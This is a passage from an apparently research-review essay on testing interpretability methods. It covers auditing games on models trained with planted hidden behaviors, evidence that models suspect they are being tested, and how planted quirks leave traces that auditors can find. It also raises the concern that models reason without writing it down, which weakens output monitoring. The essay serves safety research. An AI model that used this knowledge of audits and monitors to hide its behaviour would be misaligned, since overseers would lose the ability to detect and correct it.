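An NLA's descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description cited a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across several words. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. As with SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. Researchers can check claims about a text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way.

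To test one of those claims, that a model suspects it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed the same approach as Dutilh and colleagues. They changed the situation in ways that should make suspicion more or less likely, then checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. For instance, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like ordinary requests. Signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This supports using NLAs for comparisons, but it doesn't show how often a model is suspicious.

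*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety work. One reason is a growing concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.

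### AI agents explain known circuits

Unlike auditing games, in which analysts look for something hidden in a model, some blind tests measure whether an analyst can explain how a network works once someone has identified the relevant parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such test, AgenticInterpBench. It uses 84 InterpBench networks, which researchers had trained to follow known programs. The networks' circuits contain 163 components in total.

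The agent receives a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, but not the program. For each component, it examines the activations, proposes a function and tests the proposal with an intervention such as ablation or patching. If the test contradicts the proposal, it proposes another function. It then gives each component one of five labels and describes what the component does and what task the whole network performs. Khan and colleagues left out the two "John and Mary" networks because an agent might remember the published explanation.

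| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The agents look better when judged by their labels than by their explanations. The most common label, "mapper", applies to 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would score 44 percent. Qwen chose the right label two-thirds of the time but described the components poorly. A correct task description can also be misleading, since an agent might work out the task from the examples without learning anything from the circuit.

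The stronger agents usually proposed ideas that fitted their observations. More of their failures came later, when they planned an inadequate test, wrote code that didn't run, or never settled on an explanation. This is a problem for using such agents on unfamiliar networks, where only a test can catch a plausible but wrong idea.

Grading written explanations requires judgment, so graders can make errors too. Khan and colleagues had two language models grade each description and used the lower score. They also asked two people to grade a sample without knowing which agent had written each one. The human and automated grades agreed well.

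### When every suspect is guilty

"No difference" was the correct answer more than half the time in Dutilh and colleagues' study, so a team that reported effects everywhere would have scored badly. AuditBench doesn't penalize false positives. All 56 of its models have a planted behavior, and the auditor knows this, so it is never tested on a model without one. Nine wrong guesses also don't lower its score if the tenth is right.

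An auditor could list ten common faults of language models without investigating. If the list covered four of the 14 planted behaviors, the auditor would succeed 29 percent of the time, not far below the 35.5 percent for ordinary chat. Running the auditor without access to the model would show how much of its success comes from guessing.

There is already evidence that some tools encourage false accusations. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed a model's activations toward honesty, the model often produced false confessions of misbehavior, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. With a clean model, such confessions could have led to a wrong verdict.

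Even a modest false positive rate would matter if hidden behaviors were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden behavior, and an auditor catches 30 of them. If it also flags 10 percent of the 950 clean models, it produces 95 false positives, and only about a quarter of the models it flags have a hidden behavior. If it wrongly flags only 1 percent, about three-quarters do. AuditBench can't distinguish between these two auditors because it measures only how often they identify a behavior that is present.

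Clean models added for comparison would need similar training on harmless material. If they were untouched copies of Llama, an auditor might recognize the altered models by the effects of their extra training, without identifying any behavior. The clean models might still have faults, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks. An auditor that reports flattery in a supposedly clean model could therefore be right.

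## Designing a recovery study for an interpretability method

A recovery study for an interpretability method could use a network trained in the ordinary way, which would be realistic, but nobody knows which algorithm such a network has learned. Researchers can instead force a network to use a known algorithm, but that algorithm, or the training that imposes it, may be unlike those of ordinary networks.

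### Can planted networks be realistic enough?

One response is to treat this as an engineering problem and keep making planted networks more realistic. Many things can go wrong when a method runs on a real network, and a realistic enough planted network would expose most of them at once. Gupta and colleagues took this approach when they built InterpBench. They argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in InterpBench's small networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

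A more skeptical view is that planted networks are useful but cannot do for interpretability what benchmarks have done for AI capabilities. A program that passes a good set of tests works, however its author arrived at it, so capabilities researchers can try many ideas quickly and discard the ones that score badly. But an interpretability method that scores well on planted circuits may work only on circuits planted in that way. On this view, interpretability researchers still need to run controls, consider rival explanations and think hard about how a result could be wrong.

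Both sides want to test methods on networks with planted mechanisms, but they disagree about how much a good score should count. That depends partly on whether methods that score well on these networks also do well on ordinary ones.

Models trained to have a hidden behavior avoid part of the dilemma, because the researcher doesn't dictate how the weights produce the behavior. For the same reason, the researcher can use them only to test claims about what a model does. The researcher can check a method's report that a model prefers Italian food, but not its report of which attention heads are responsible, because there is no known mechanism to compare it with.

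### When the right answer is not on the list

A recovery study can test a method only on mechanisms the researcher thought to plant. A real network may use a mechanism that nobody has thought of, which is a case of misspecification, and many methods will still return an answer. A circuit search that ranks every edge will produce a top ten even if the network contains nothing like the expected circuit, just as the ordinary reward learner returned a learning rate for players with a side bias. Model comparison has the same problem, which Wilson and Collins call the "elephant in the room" in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The winning model is only the best of those the researcher considered, and there are infinitely many others.

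Success on planted mechanisms is therefore not sufficient. It is usually necessary, but planting can create obstacles that real networks don't have, such as the very small gradients in InterpBench's networks. Before rejecting a method that fails, a researcher should plant the same mechanism in another way and see whether the method fails again.

### Do results carry over?

Mueller and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they ran ten circuit-finding methods on a planted "John and Mary" circuit and on the same task in ordinary language models. For the planted circuit, they could measure how well each method ranked the true edges. For the ordinary models, they measured how far each method's circuits departed from the full model's behavior, averaged over many circuit sizes. These are some of the results:

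| Method | Planted circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking of edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, replacing signals with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, replacing signals with those from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

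Patching every edge separately was the best of the ten methods on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted circuit. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between the planted circuit and GPT-2 is about zero. The correlation between the planted circuit and Qwen-2.5 is 0.65, compared with 0.47 between the two ordinary models. The ranking on the planted circuit therefore predicted the ranking on Qwen-2.5 at least as well as the GPT-2 ranking did. A large part of the problem may be that rankings vary between networks, whether or not the networks contain a planted circuit.

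These correlations are rough, partly because there was only one planted network. Edge-by-edge patching is also so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain some of its erratic results. The score for ordinary models is a different kind of measure from the one for the planted network. It is computed by replacing signals with those from other inputs, so it favors methods that search in the same way. Still, some broad differences carried over, as the two methods that select whole components instead of edges were in the bottom half on all three networks.

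Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report better agreement for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The contrast they found between Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs also appears on real language models, as does a near tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. But researchers already knew about these patterns, so correctly predicting how a new type of SAE would rank on real models would be stronger evidence. Korznikov and colleagues also used the same planted features with their own settings and got a different ranking.

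There is good evidence that the usual way of planting hidden behaviors in models makes them too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models trained this way with their original versions. The researchers ran both versions on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in their activations. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, this difference translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model bring up baking when asked for a joke. An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the models. The paper suggests that the models had overfitted to a subject all their training examples shared.

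*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the planting method matters. The researchers gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks using activation oracles, steering (adding a vector to a model's activations as it writes), and two "lens" methods that translate activations into likely words.

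Success varied widely between versions of the same quirk, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find often differed between quirks and between base models. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into one of the model's original training stages, usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The oracles' average accuracy was 16 percent on these models and 11 percent on those made with the most realistic method, compared with 41 percent on all the directly trained models.

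*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the trace, though it sometimes weakens the planted behavior. Szablewski and colleagues found this remedy unreliable. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in the other four. A score from one way of planting a quirk may therefore not apply to quirks planted another way, let alone to quirks that arise naturally, which they didn't test.

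Rankings of methods can be steadier than their scores. *Pando* (2026) trained 240 models in each of three text formats and compared four AI agents that used different interpretability methods in a scenario about buying cars. The same two agents took the top two places in all nine comparisons, although they often swapped first place. However, the formats differed much less than Szablewski and colleagues' training methods, and all the models had planted mechanisms.

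### Planning the study

A researcher can't remove the dilemma, but can design a study that limits its effect. The first step is to write down the exact claim the method is supposed to support. "The method finds meaningful structure" is too vague for any result to contradict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes interpretability methods in terms of the explanations they can return, the question they are used to answer about the network, and how they measure error. For the network that adds three numbers, the explanations might be "it adds the first two first" and "it adds the last two first". The question is what happens to the output when the stored sum is replaced with the one from another input, and the error is the percentage of outputs that the chosen explanation predicts incorrectly.

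The next step is to choose which mechanisms to plant. The study needs networks that use the claimed algorithm, networks that do the same task with a serious rival algorithm, and null networks. Without the rival, a method that reports the first algorithm for every network capable of addition would look perfect. Wilson and Collins warn against straw men and advise putting as much effort into fitting rival models as into fitting the favored one. The right null depends on the claim, and a good one here would be a network that adds all three numbers in a single step, because it gets every answer right without storing an intermediate sum. A network with random weights would be too easy to distinguish from one that uses the claimed algorithm.

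To get a null baseline for hidden behaviors using few resources, Szablewski and colleagues checked how often a method seemed to reveal one quirk in models they had trained to have a different one.

The planted networks should also match the target network in size, sparsity and noise, because a method that can search 20 components may fail with 20,000. Cognitive modelers simulate the parameter values they find in real participants for the same reason. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their artificial activations the same typical length as those in one layer of Pythia-160M. When the right value is unknown, as with the number of features in a real model, the study should test a range of values.

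The groups should also show their quirks at similar rates, since a method may find a quirk more easily just because one version of a model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore matched the rates. They also had a language model guess each quirk from ordinary outputs, and left some of the submarine models out of their main results because the guesses were too accurate.

Before seeing any answers, the researcher should fix the method's settings, including its thresholds, prompts, layers and type of ablation. Otherwise, the researcher could keep adjusting them until the planted mechanism appears, which isn't possible with a real network. Any tuning should use a separate set of networks with planted mechanisms. Mueller and colleagues provide separate data for finding circuits, tuning methods and testing them.

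The study should then test the whole pipeline, including the person or AI system that interprets the output, because a good tool can still lead to a wrong conclusion. For oracles and steering, Szablewski and colleagues had one language model propose a quirk without knowing the answer and another grade the proposal. For the lens methods, they skipped the proposal and had the output graded directly, which is an easier test.

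Running the pipeline several times shows how much a score varies by chance. Chanin ran a set of SAE tests five times each on the same SAE, with different random seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.2 percent of the mean score on the most stable tests, but 23 percent on one version of targeted probe perturbation.

### A worked example

The results belong in a confusion matrix and an inversion matrix. The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher builds 50 networks that use algorithm A, 50 that use a rival, B, and 50 null networks that use neither. For each network, the method reports A, B or neither:

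| Networks | Reports A | Reports B | Reports neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Algorithm B | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Null | 10 | 5 | 35 |

The method finds algorithm A in 80 percent of the networks that use it, but only 40 of its 65 reports of A are right. If a real network is equally likely to be any of the three kinds, a report of A has a 62 percent chance of being right.

The three kinds may not be equally likely. Suppose the researcher thinks that A and B each have a 20 percent chance of being the real network's algorithm, and that there is a 60 percent chance it uses neither. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a report of A is right is

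$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.16}{0.34} = 47\%$$

The same calculation for each possible report gives the diagonal of the inversion matrix:

| Report | Right, with equal priors | Right, with priors of 20%, 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 47% |
| B | 73% | 59% |
| Neither | 80% | 92% |

A report of A raises the probability of A from 20 to 47 percent, but the report is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Nobody knows the true priors, so the researcher should publish the confusion matrix and let readers apply their own priors.

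With only 50 networks per group, the rates are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for 40 out of 50 is about 67 to 89 percent. For the null networks, the interval for 10 out of 50 is 11 to 33 percent, and varying this rate alone across its interval would change the 47 percent figure to between 56 and 38 percent. With 200 networks per group, the interval for an 80 percent success rate would shrink to about 74 to 85 percent.

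These intervals assume that the networks are independent. Szablewski and colleagues found that shuffling the order of the training data barely changed their results for the cake quirk, while changing the training method often changed them a lot. Fifty networks that share a training method and differ only in their random seeds may therefore reveal little about other training methods. Suppose instead that the 50 networks came from ten training methods, five from each, and that the five results for each method were either all successes or all failures. The researcher would effectively have eight successes out of ten, with an interval of 49 to 94 percent.

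A stricter threshold might make reports of A more trustworthy. If the method reported A for only 32, 4 and 1 of the networks in the three groups, it would miss more true cases of A, but with the unequal priors a report of A would be right 82 percent of the time. The researcher would have to choose this threshold on one set of networks and measure its error rates on another.

### After the method has chosen

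The study should also include networks that break the method's assumptions, because a real network probably breaks some of them. A researcher could store the sum nonlinearly, split it between two redundant components, or use an algorithm, C, that the method can't report. For a network that uses C, the best the method can do is report "neither." Suppose half of the "neither" cases in the example used C, and the method reported A for half of those. With the same 20 percent priors for A and B, a report of A would be right 37 percent of the time instead of 47.

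Breaking one assumption at a time is more informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how their features were correlated, how often they appeared, how much their strengths varied and how deep their hierarchies went. The same types of SAE generally performed best, but when feature strengths varied a great deal, standard SAEs became better than Matryoshka SAEs at matching the planted directions. This matters to anyone working with a real model whose features vary that much in strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns", which nobody can vary on purpose.

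The last step is to return to the real network and test the method's explanation on new interventions. The recovery study measures how often the method is right, but this explanation could be one of its mistakes. The interventions should be ones where A and B would produce different outputs, like the swap from 4, 5, 9 that distinguished the two orders of addition. An output that matches neither algorithm would count against both.

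*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists harder tests, such as predicting unusual failures or building a replacement for part of the network. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues tested their explanation of how curve detectors work in an image-recognition network by replacing the detectors with simple handmade versions. Cognitive modelers do a similar check when they simulate the winning model to see whether it can do the task.

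### Tuning a method to the test

Once a benchmark is public, researchers will adapt their methods to it, intentionally or not. Mueller and colleagues note that repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that hold only for those tasks. They therefore judge methods on a private test set, which for the "John and Mary" task contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

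A private test set prevents a method from succeeding by memorizing examples, but researchers can still adapt the method to the way the benchmark's builders planted the mechanisms. If every network in a benchmark has very small gradients, the private ones do too, and a method that avoids gradients will keep its advantage. A better safeguard is to hold back an entire planting method and use it only for the final test. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on models made in many different ways, including models that learned by imitation, which are hard to interpret but take few resources to make.

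Chance can also produce apparent progress. Suppose ten teams have equally good methods that succeed on 80 percent of planted networks, and each team tests its method on its own set of 50. The best of the ten will typically score about 88 percent. If everyone adopts the winner and repeats the process, published scores will rise steadily even though the methods are no better.

Comparisons of SAEs may have a similar problem. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each and evaluated them on 34 measures. Only seven measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were for reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant only once would have chosen among them largely by luck.

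### What it costs

Gupta and colleagues needed about one to eight hours on a single graphics processor to train each of their networks. At that rate, the 150 networks in the invented example would take 150 to 1,200 hours, not counting tuning or networks with broken assumptions. This is manageable for small networks, but computing time rises quickly with size. Even with models of about a billion parameters, Szablewski and colleagues could run only one of their four methods on all the imitators. Artificial activations take much less time, and training an SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard data takes 15 to 20 minutes.

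People's time may be the tighter limit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the time and mental effort required as one reason researchers have often failed to validate their hypotheses properly. Starting small helps because if a method reports algorithm A for eight of the first ten null networks, the researcher can stop there and fix the method.

Existing studies already take most of these steps, though rarely all together. The step they neglect most is including a serious rival. InterpBench's main experiments score how much of a planted circuit each method finds, but they don't test whether a method can distinguish between two algorithms for the same task. A researcher could build such a test with existing tools by writing two programs that do the same task in different ways, compiling both with Tracr, and using InterpBench's training procedure to turn each into a set of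 more realistic networks.
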